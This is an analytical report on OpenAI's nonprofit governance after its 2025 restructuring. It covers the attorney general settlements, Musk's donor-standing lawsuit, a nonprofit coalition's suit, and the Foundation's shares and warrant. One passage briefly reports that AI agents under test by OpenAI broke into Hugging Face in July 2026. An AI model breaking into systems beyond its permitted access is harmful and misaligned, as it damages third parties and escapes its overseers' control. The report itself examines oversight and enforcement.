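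OpenAI replied that the nonprofit was still in control and now had money as well. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, saying the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The point is reasonable because a charity with a large stake can do some good now, while a right to profits above a very high cap might never pay anything.

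Bonta defended the result in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. Jennings emphasised that the mission would take priority and that her office would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities.

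Not For Private Gain accepted part of this defence, calling the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. This seems the fairest assessment. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control over safety, which OpenAI had proposed to end, but they allowed the nonprofit to give up most of its direct authority over the rest of the business and its claim on the largest possible profits.

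### The limits of state supervision

Before the restructuring, Aprill and colleagues warned that regulators' depleted budgets would make it hard for them to intervene, and described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. Jennings did intervene, but she needed outside help. Her office hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Her spokesman said that action on this scale "does not happen often" and usually involves nonprofit hospitals.

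An attorney general's office can more easily assemble such a team for one large transaction than supervise an AI company for decades. California can recover the cost of experts only when they review a transaction that requires 21 days' notice, not when they check ordinary decisions about training and releasing models. The foundation pays these costs, so the money comes from the charity that the state is protecting.

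Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, but most of the people OpenAI promised to benefit live elsewhere. Both states also want to keep the company. California's memorandum mentions jobs, tax revenue and a contribution to the economy of more than $1 billion a year. Delaware Governor Matt Meyer said in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) that he was proud OpenAI would continue to call Delaware home. There is no evidence that either attorney general softened the terms for this reason, but a successor might hesitate to start a dispute that could drive away a major employer.

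Because the negotiations were private, the public also can't see everything the offices agreed to rely on. California's memorandum defines the safety committee's powers partly by referring to a document the nonprofit's board approved in September 2024. In Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign was still asking OpenAI to publish that document almost two years later. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly which decisions the committee may block.

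A settlement can also become useful to the company. In April 2026 OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Elon Musk, who was suing over the restructuring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware* reports that OpenAI said his suit could undermine the October 2025 agreements. An attorney general who has publicly defended a settlement has some reason to want it to survive, even if their duty is to the charity's beneficiaries.

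Moving to another state could weaken this supervision but would not automatically end it. The memorandum allows OpenAI to leave California after 21 days' notice if its directors' duties justify the move. The memorandum's other terms would still apply, and the San Francisco court would keep jurisdiction over disputes about them. But California's general power over out-of-state charities depends on whether they do business or hold assets in the state, so that power could shrink if OpenAI moved most of its operations.

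Reincorporating outside Delaware could change who oversees OpenAI, because Delaware governs the internal affairs of companies and charities incorporated there. If OpenAI Group alone reincorporated in Texas, Delaware could still supervise the foundation's decision to allow the move. If the foundation moved too, its existing assets would remain charitable, but the main responsibility for policing its directors could pass to an attorney general who had made no agreement with OpenAI.

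### Enforcement through December 2026

As of December 2026, neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the October 2025 agreements. Most of the available evidence is about whether OpenAI complied voluntarily.

The safety committee has used at least some of its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is better evidence of real control than Weissman had in 2025, although the public doesn't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

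OpenAI also filled the second foundation-only seat on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, accepted that this met the requirement but objected that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards. California's wording says that one "current" director besides Kolter will serve only on the foundation's board, which could mean that a new appointment was not enough and someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. Delaware's version simply requires two foundation-only directors.

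A much harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would supervise its investigation. Not For Private Gain argued that the foundation was supposed to oversee decisions like how OpenAI tested and monitored the agents. The campaign found no public evidence of what the committee knew beforehand, or that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This lack of evidence shows how little outsiders can learn about the committee's work even after a serious failure, though it doesn't prove a legal breach.

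State officials took other action against OpenAI that year. In June, 42 attorneys general jointly demanded documents about its business practices and effects on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). In November, Bonta sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which Bonta could have used even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

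## Who else may sue: Musk v. OpenAI and the standing of donors and the public

When a charity strays from its purpose and the attorney general does nothing, usually nobody else can sue it. American judges have traditionally turned away both donors and the people the charity was meant to help. Elon Musk tested this rule by suing OpenAI in 2024. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that he could sue as a donor, but he lost that May because he had sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to him.

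### Why donors and beneficiaries usually can't sue

Someone who gives $1,000 to a food bank no longer owns the money, and has probably taken a tax deduction for it. The food bank's clients don't own it either, because a charity for hungry people doesn't owe any one of them a meal. Judges also worry that lawsuits would use up a charity's funds. If one in a thousand of a food bank's 50,000 donors sued each year over how it spent their money, it would have to defend 50 new cases annually.

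The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of trust law, allows suits by an attorney general, a fellow trustee or someone with a "special interest" in the charity, but specifically excludes the donor. The third version, from 2012, also allows the donor to sue.

California's highest court had already loosened the rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). A minority of the college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The court allowed the suit, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity and trustees are too few to burden a charity with many lawsuits. It said less about donors, which left their standing open to dispute between Musk and OpenAI sixty years later.

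### What Musk gave OpenAI

Musk donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). He paid $5 million per quarter at first, and $12.7 million of his donations covered rent for OpenAI's offices. OpenAI (2025) reported in its motion that it received about $133 million in charitable contributions in those years, so Musk gave more than a quarter of that total.

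Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly, first through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend which charity receives the money, but the fund owns it and may reject the recommendation.

Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. This was hard to prove. Courthouse News reported that, apart from a series of emails, no contract or gift document set out terms. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Sam Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in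 February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

Musk did give clear instructions with one gift, a donation of Teslas for four employees he named, and those employees received the cars. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations. OpenAI argued that Musk's money came with only the limits that apply to any gift to a charity.

Musk and his company xAI brought 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, and Musk later dropped his claim that it had broken an implied one. His main remaining argument was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the purpose he had attached. He argued that OpenAI had breached that duty by moving its technology and staff into a for-profit business.

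### The rulings before trial

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. A plaintiff who wants such an order has to show that they will probably win, and she wrote that whether the emails had created a trust "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she also said that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", according to Fortune (2025). She offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest in it.

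OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the key facts. It argued that Musk had no standing, for two main reasons.

OpenAI first argued that California had never adopted the 2012 rule that lets donors sue. It cited a 2007 appeal decision describing it as "well established" that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust without a reversionary interest, a right to get the property back. Musk admitted he had no such right. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly look to the newer Restatement for guidance, and that they didn't have to adopt it phrase by phrase.

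She relied heavily on *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a donor endowed a university chair in heart and chest surgery. The gift agreement said the money would go to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet its conditions. When UCLA failed to appoint a qualified professor, the donor sued, and a California appeal court held that the attorney general's powers did not prevent the donor from suing.

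OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money when he paid it to the intermediaries. The federal appeals court for California had recently rejected a suit by Philip Pinkert, who complained that his donor-advised fund charged excessive fees. Pinkert had kept the right to recommend charities but had no right to decide how the fund paid its costs. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk was in a better position because he had used his right to recommend OpenAI, the funds had followed his advice, and he was suing the charity that received the money.

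In January 2026 she ruled for Musk on both points. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that a condition has no effect if it merely repeats the charity's mission. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research. A jury would have to hear evidence about whether Musk had attached his two conditions.

The ruling favors donors, and an appeal court might not agree with all of it. The donor in *L.B. Research* had a written agreement that said where the money would go after a breach, whereas Musk had emails. Extending that case to him also revives the worry about too many lawsuits, since many donors could say they gave on condition that the charity kept to its mission. Donors must prove that they attached the condition when they gave, which does limit such suits, but the charity may have to go through an expensive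 trial before it can rely on that requirement.

### Lost on timing

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. She accepted it that day and dismissed the claims.

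Musk filed in August 2024. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates match time limits of three years for breach of trust and two years for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly kept. The third claim accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping with the breach. Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024.

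The time limit normally starts when a claimant discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk said he learned the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If the three-year limit started then, it expired in September 2023, eleven months before he filed.

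| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can Musk sue as a donor? | Yes, the judge ruled before trial |
| Did giving through intermediaries end his right to sue? | No, the judge ruled before trial |
| Did he attach conditions to his gifts? | Undecided |
| Did OpenAI breach a charitable trust? | Undecided |
| Did Microsoft help with a breach? | Undecided |
| Did Musk's own conduct bar his claims? | Undecided |
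| Did he sue in time? | No, the jury found, and the judge agreed |

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. In late July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* still described his appeal as a promise. The appeal it reported as under way was xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case. Appeal judges rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. An appeal by Musk could also hurt other donors, because OpenAI could defend its win by arguing that he never had standing. Unlike the January ruling, an appeal ruling on that point would bind federal judges across the western United States.

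The case also illustrates both sides of the argument about donor lawsuits. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI and had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so he was the sort of plaintiff who might invoke a charity's purpose to harm a rival. But his lawyers obtained documents that the public would probably never have seen otherwise. In one, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote privately in 2017 that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". An OpenAI witness also testified that the old cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion", the best public indication of how remote the nonprofit's claim on anything above the cap was.

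### People with a stronger right to sue

A donor can avoid most of Musk's problems by writing down the conditions and what happens if the charity breaks them. In 2016, Musk could have signed a one-page agreement that sent his money to another AI charity if OpenAI moved its main research into a for-profit company. He would then have had a contract and a clear breach, and the other charity would have had a reason to help him sue. He would have had to give the money directly, though, because donor-advised funds don't let donors impose binding conditions.

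Such an agreement protects the gift much better than it protects what the charity builds with it. At the company's valuation in late 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, over 3,000 times what Musk gave. Transferring Musk's $38 million elsewhere would hardly have changed who benefits from OpenAI. A condition matters at that scale only if it covers shares the charity later acquires and technology it later develops, and few charities would accept that from one donor.

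Directors are in the best position to sue. California's nonprofit law lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, and since *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) a director who sues while in office can continue after losing the seat. A former director can't start a case, so Musk might have had a much easier route to court before he resigned in 2018. The same goes for the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 and then left the board. OpenAI disputes that this law applies to a Delaware nonprofit, but Gonzalez Rogers held that it does because OpenAI has its headquarters and does most of its work in California.

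Some nonprofits also have members, who vote on matters such as the choice of directors and can sometimes sue in the organisation's name. Musk was a member of OpenAI until he left. Many charities have no members besides their directors, but one that wanted outside supervision could give membership to universities or other charities.

Finally, an attorney general can let a private person sue on the state's behalf as a "relator". The relator usually pays for the case, and the attorney general keeps control of it. This would suit an understaffed office facing a rich company, but it doesn't help when the office has decided not to act. California's attorney general rejected Musk's application to become a relator.

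### Can all of humanity sue?

Beneficiaries can sometimes claim a special interest, but only when they belong to a small and clearly defined group. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a charity planned to sell a home for poor, elderly widows in Georgetown, Washington. The court let a group of widows sue because the home served so few people that the group could represent them all without exposing the charity to endless claims. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit "all of humanity", which is the opposite of a small, defined group. Another obstacle is that directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, as Aprill and colleagues explain, so an individual can't easily claim that the directors breached a duty owed to her.

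In federal court, Article III of the Constitution also requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court order would likely remedy. Someone who objects only that OpenAI has become too commercial is no more injured than anyone else, and federal judges leave such complaints to elected officials. A translator who has lost work to ChatGPT has a concrete injury, but she would have to show that she lost the work because OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, and a nonprofit OpenAI might have released the same product.

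A class action, in which a few people sue for a much larger group, doesn't solve this. The people who bring it need standing themselves. They must also represent the group fairly, and people disagree about what would benefit humanity. Some want OpenAI to slow down, while others want cheap access to its best models as soon as possible, so a court could hardly treat them as having one interest.

The number of people isn't the main obstacle, however. If a trust promised every living person an equal share of the $488.12 billion in the earlier example and kept the money, each of them would have lost about $61, which is a concrete injury with an obvious remedy. Even at 50 cents per person, notifying everyone about a class action would cost $4 billion, less than 1% of the money at stake.

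Members of the public could plausibly have standing if someone promised to pay each of them, but not if the promise was to benefit people in general. The trust documents would still need to say that individuals can sue. Otherwise a court might treat the trust as an ordinary charity and leave enforcement to an attorney general.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division in state court in San Francisco. Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată* names the nonprofits as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the court to ban further development of the most dangerous AI systems until the companies can control them safely. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI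 division* reports that the nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the community.

The groups are trying to protect everyone, but they can't sue under California's unfair-practices law simply as members of the public. Voters ended such suits in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

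An advocacy group can meet this test by showing its own expenses. In 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy. Public Citizen and the others could argue that they had to divert staff from other work to deal with dangerous AI. They couldn't count the cost of preparing the lawsuit, and the companies would probably answer that these groups campaign about technology anyway. The nuisance argument similarly requires a private plaintiff to show an injury different in kind from the public's.

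The groups probably have a better chance of establishing standing in a state court than in a federal one. Article III doesn't bind state courts, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court said an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy it dislikes. Even if the groups had standing, a judge would still have to decide whether a law about business practices can justify halting an entire field of research. As of December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on either question.

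Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court four days later, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As attorney general, he doesn't need to show that his office lost anything. If the nonprofits fail on standing and his case continues, that will be strong evidence that the public still depends on its officials to sue on its behalf.

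Even if the nonprofits won completely, no company would have to share its profits. Their standing would rest on their own lost staff time, and the order they want would restrict what the companies build. A group that wanted to enforce a benefit pledge this way would have to show that it lost money because the company broke the pledge. A charity that had hired people in expectation of a promised grant might be able to show this, but a member of the public almost certainly couldn't.

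### Writing a right to sue into the documents

Because the law gives outsiders little right to sue, whoever drafts a benefit pledge could write that right into it. In the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, the distributor can already sue the company for payment. Geoffrey Manne's "contract plaintiff" would be an outsider who monitors the distributor.

Putting the monitor's rights in a signed agreement would avoid most of the argument in Musk's case. The monitor would also have a duty to pay attention. A contract plaintiff with a right to OpenAI's records in 2018 would have seen the plans for the for-profit subsidiary and could have sued well within three years. But a monitor that receives a document can't easily claim later that it didn't know, so the contract should also set a long time limit for suing, which Delaware allows.

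Federal courts might still ask what injury the monitor had suffered. One solution is to give it a small share of any money it recovers. If a windfall fund's managers steered $2 billion to a company they own, and the monitor recovered the money and kept 1%, it would earn $20 million and the fund would get back $1.98 billion. In 2000, the Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement that lets people sue over frauds against the government and keep part of the proceeds. The monitor should also have to pay the fund's costs if it brings a hopeless case, because the 1% might otherwise encourage it to sue over every disputed grant.

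Keeping the monitor independent is harder. Managers who choose their own fund's monitor will be tempted to pick one who is unlikely to object, and if they can amend the founding documents, they can remove the monitor altogether. An outside body, such as a group of universities, should appoint the monitor, and nobody should be able to cancel the monitor's rights without the consent of the monitor or a court. Two monitors would be better than one, because each could expose the other's failure to act.

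Manne's idea could also help if the distributor is reluctant to sue the company. The contract could say that if the distributor hasn't sued within, say, 90 days of a missed payment, the contract plaintiff may sue instead and have the money paid to the fund. That would remove the largest gap in the 2020 proposal's enforcement with very little downside.

The other remedy would give individuals a right to challenge how the fund manages the windfall. This is appealing when the money is supposed to belong to everyone, since a villager whose clinic never received a promised grant may know more about the problem than a monitor in London or New York. But if only one person in a million brought a case each year, the fund would face 8,000 cases annually. A rival company could also recruit and pay some of the challengers, so they should have to disclose who is funding them.

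The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a workable model. Since 1993, two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to the panel, which can investigate and publish its findings but can't order the Bank to do anything. A windfall fund could set up a similar panel and require the contract plaintiff to take up any complaint the panel upholds or explain publicly why not. Individuals could go to court themselves in a few cases, such as when the fund withholds a payment it owes them or refuses to publish its accounts. They shouldn't be able to sue just because they disagree with the fund's spending choices, such as paying for schools instead of malaria nets.

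Both rights work only if someone writes them down while the company still needs the public's goodwill. None of the individuals or nonprofits in these cases had such rights, and California's memorandum with OpenAI doesn't give outsiders an express right to enforce it.

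## Shares handed over in advance: the OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

A shareholder usually doesn't have to sue to get paid, whereas a creditor may have to sue every time a payment falls due. If a company declares a $10 billion dividend, a holder of 26% of its shares gets $2.6 billion on the same day as everyone else. The company can't quietly pay that holder less, because shares of the same class carry the same rights. It would have to cheat all the shareholders, including investors with good lawyers. A gift of shares is therefore fairly close to a self-enforcing promise, which a company keeps because breaking it would leave the company worse off.

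The drawback is that a shareholder can't demand a particular sum. Directors decide whether to pay a dividend, whereas a Windfall Clause creates a debt that a judge can calculate. Shareholders also get nothing from a failed company until its lenders and suppliers have been paid.

### The Foundation's shrinking percentage

The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group when the October 2025 restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All these shareholders own the same type of stock, so they gain or lose in proportion to their holdings.

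The Foundation's percentage has since fallen through dilution. When a company sells new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller part of a company that now has more cash. Dilution had already reduced Microsoft's stake. Francine McKenna, who writes about accounting and corporate governance, notes that the stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. OpenAI raised another $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If all of that money also bought new shares, and the valuation includes it, the Foundation now has about 22%, worth $275 billion.

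The Foundation's stake shrank by four percentage points, but its value more than doubled. Dilution is harmful mainly when a company sells shares for less than they are worth or wastes the money. But OpenAI will probably need to sell many more shares. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Raising $40 billion at the November price would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 21.3%.

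Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's Class N shares, so the Foundation keeps its power to appoint the company's directors. But the Not For Private Gain campaign's list of decisions that need the Foundation's approval doesn't include ordinary share sales, and the Foundation can resist those only through the directors it appoints. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights will continue after a stock-market listing. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that the listing is planned for 2027.

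### How the warrant works

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares on set terms. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, around October 2040. The number of shares it receives depends on how far the share price exceeds a set price when the warrant expires. OpenAI hasn't published the set price or the number of shares the warrant covers.

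Suppose a share was worth $1 at the restructuring and the warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 shares at $10 each. If the price in 2040 is $20, the Foundation gains $10 per share, or $1,000, which the company could pay by handing over 50 shares. At $11 the gain is $100, or about nine shares, and at $9 the warrant is worthless. As OpenAI describes the warrant, the Foundation would also get nothing from it if the price reached $30 in 2035 but fell to $9 by 2040.

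The Foundation's tax filing gives some indication of the warrant's size. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant. Under the standard option-pricing formula, with a 4% interest rate and share-price volatility of 60% a year, the right to buy a share in 15 years for ten times today's price is worth about half of today's price. On that basis, a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover roughly 10% of the company. With volatility of 40%, it would cover about 24%, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

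The warrant's size matters because critics think the nonprofit sold too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it previously held most of the rights to the company's future profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer to this criticism. On the filing's figures, the warrant lifts the Foundation's claim from 26% of the company's value to about 31%, which is a useful addition but still far short of the majority Mowshowitz wanted.

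### If OpenAI's value rose tenfold or twentyfold

OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring. Suppose its value reaches $5 trillion or $10 trillion in October 2040, the Foundation has kept all its shares, and OpenAI has issued no new shares since November 2026. Suppose the warrant covers 10% of the shares that existed at the restructuring, at a price of ten times their value then. For the Windfall Clause, assume that yearly pre-tax profit is 5% of the company's value and that the world economy produces $111 trillion a year, as it did in 2024.

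| OpenAI's value | Share price, compared with October 2025 | Foundation's shares | Warrant | Windfall Clause payment for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 8.5 times | $1.1 trillion | Nothing | $1.4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 17 times | $2.2 trillion | About $350 billion | $3.9 billion |

The warrant pays nothing in the first row, even though the company's value has risen tenfold, because there are now about 18% more shares than at the restructuring and each share has gained less than the company as a whole. The company would have to be worth about $5.9 trillion before the warrant paid anything, and each new sale of shares raises that figure.

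Because the clause pays out every year, it's fairer to value its payments as a stream. At 20 times one year's payment, the same multiple of profit used to value the company, they would be worth $28 billion and $78 billion, still a small fraction of the Foundation's stake. The illustrative brackets take more than 22% of pre-tax profit only when profits exceed about 11% of gross world product. If the company pays 21% tax before shareholders receive anything, the clause overtakes the stake when profits reach about 7% of gross world product. The clause would yield nothing for now, since Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

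But the Foundation received its shares in exchange for rights it already owned, while a signatory to the clause gives money away for goodwill. Very few boards would give a quarter of their company to charity in return for goodwill.

### A clause that pays in shares

O'Keefe and colleagues allow for a cheaper version in which the distributor receives shares only if a windfall arrives. One possible instrument is a contingent convertible bond, a loan that turns into shares when a stated event occurs. Banks issue these bonds so that their debts shrink when they run short of capital, whereas a windfall version would convert when the company did extremely well.

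For example, the distributor could hold a bond that converts into 10% of the company's shares the first time yearly profit passes 1% of gross world product. Shareholders would give up almost nothing before then, so the promise would have a low expected cost, like the original clause. After conversion, the distributor would collect 10% of every dividend. The distributor would have to prove only once that the company had reached the threshold, instead of arguing about profits every year.

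The company would have a strong incentive to keep its profit just below the threshold. With a world economy of $111 trillion, raising its profit from $1.1 trillion to $1.12 trillion would require it to give up a tenth of its shares. Converting the bond in small steps as profits rose would reduce this incentive. The contract should also promise a percentage of the company's shares, or adjust the number of shares promised when the company issues more. Otherwise the company could shrink the distributor's stake before the distributor received anything.

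O'Keefe and colleagues prefer non-voting shares, and their discussion of a "Sovereign Automation Fund" gives further reasons to avoid voting shares. To set it up, a government or nonprofit would buy shares in AI companies, pay out the dividends, and give votes that can't be sold to a group such as everyone in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues like that the fund would start immediately, so companies would get used to it before large sums were at stake. But directors could respond to the purchases with a "poison pill", which typically lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one holder's stake passes a limit, often as low as 10% or 15%. Large stakes in several competing AI companies could also attract antitrust scrutiny.

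Non-voting shares would avoid most of these problems, but they would give the distributor less protection if the voting shareholders decided to keep the profits in the company.

### Withheld dividends and new share classes

Courts rarely force a company to pay dividends. In the famous exception, Michigan's highest court ordered Ford to pay about $19 million in 1919, after Henry Ford said he would rather spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. A modern AI company could plausibly say that it needed all its profits for computing power.

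The Foundation can raise money by selling shares instead, which should be easier after a listing. Selling 5% of its current holding would bring in nearly $14 billion. If it sold 5% of what remained every year for ten years, its 22% stake would fall to about 13%, even without dilution. It would keep the Class N shares, but more and more of the company's future profits would belong to other shareholders.

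A company can also create shares that rank ahead of existing ones. If investors put in $100 billion for a new class of shares that repays them first, and the company is later sold for $120 billion, everyone else, including the charity, splits the remaining $20 billion. Delaware law generally doesn't give ordinary shareholders a separate vote on a new class just because it ranks ahead of them, so a distributor should secure the right to that vote by contract.

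Voting power can shift in the same way. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes how Anthropic, between drafts of its listing documents, added a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on everything put to stockholders but no right to profits. The share doesn't directly reduce anyone's dividends, but a charity with ordinary voting shares would have far less influence over decisions that reduce them.

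The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is an agreement between the company and the Foundation, whose boards have nearly the same members. They could agree to cancel the warrant or raise its set price without giving California the 21 days' notice that some other changes require. An attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for giving away a charitable asset, but might learn about it late. Adding these changes to the list that requires notice would fix this.

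### A charity that profits from risk

The Foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI when safety requires it, yet almost all its wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. The warrant worsens this conflict of interest because it pays out only after exceptional growth.

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI can choose between two strategies. The cautious one is certain to raise the share price to eight times its 2025 level, which would make the Foundation's shares worth $1.04 trillion. The reckless one has a 40% chance of raising the price to twenty times that level and a 60% chance of destroying the company. The shares have the same expected value either way. But a warrant over 10% of the company would be worth $500 billion at twenty times the 2025 price, so the reckless strategy has an expected value to the Foundation $200 billion higher. This calculation leaves out any harm to people who own no shares.

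The same defect was arguably worse under the old structure, because the nonprofit's claim began only after investors had reached their cap. The October 2025 agreements put the mission first on safety, but following them may require the Foundation to disregard hundreds of billions of dollars that could pay for medical research. Selling some shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere would make that easier. A future warrant could also be written to lapse if the company broke specified safety commitments.

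### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Charitable foundations have long controlled large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The closest comparison with OpenAI is Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes, because some of its shares belong to a special class with ten times the voting power of the listed ones. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell those special shares.

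Under Danish law, the founder of a commercial foundation must give up the assets permanently. The foundation has no owners, and the Danish Business Authority, a permanent regulator, supervises it. The board can't change the foundation's purpose without official approval, and the regulator can remove directors who fail in their duties. American attorneys general have broadly similar powers over charities, but few have staff whose regular job is to monitor a foundation that runs a multinational company.

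The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it can use its votes. In 2025, after the company's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the foundation and the company's board disagreed over how quickly the board should change. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. This is good evidence that a foundation with little more than a quarter of the shares can control a huge business, but much weaker evidence that it would slow the business down, because the dispute was about commercial performance.

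The Danish foundation also receives steady dividends from Novo Nordisk, which makes large profits. In 2024 the foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner (roughly $1.5 billion) in grants, around 1% of its holding company's assets. Foundation ownership doesn't guarantee generous annual giving, even when the company can easily afford it.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid out

The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away around $41 million that year. Almost all of this was a single round of $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits' work included technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

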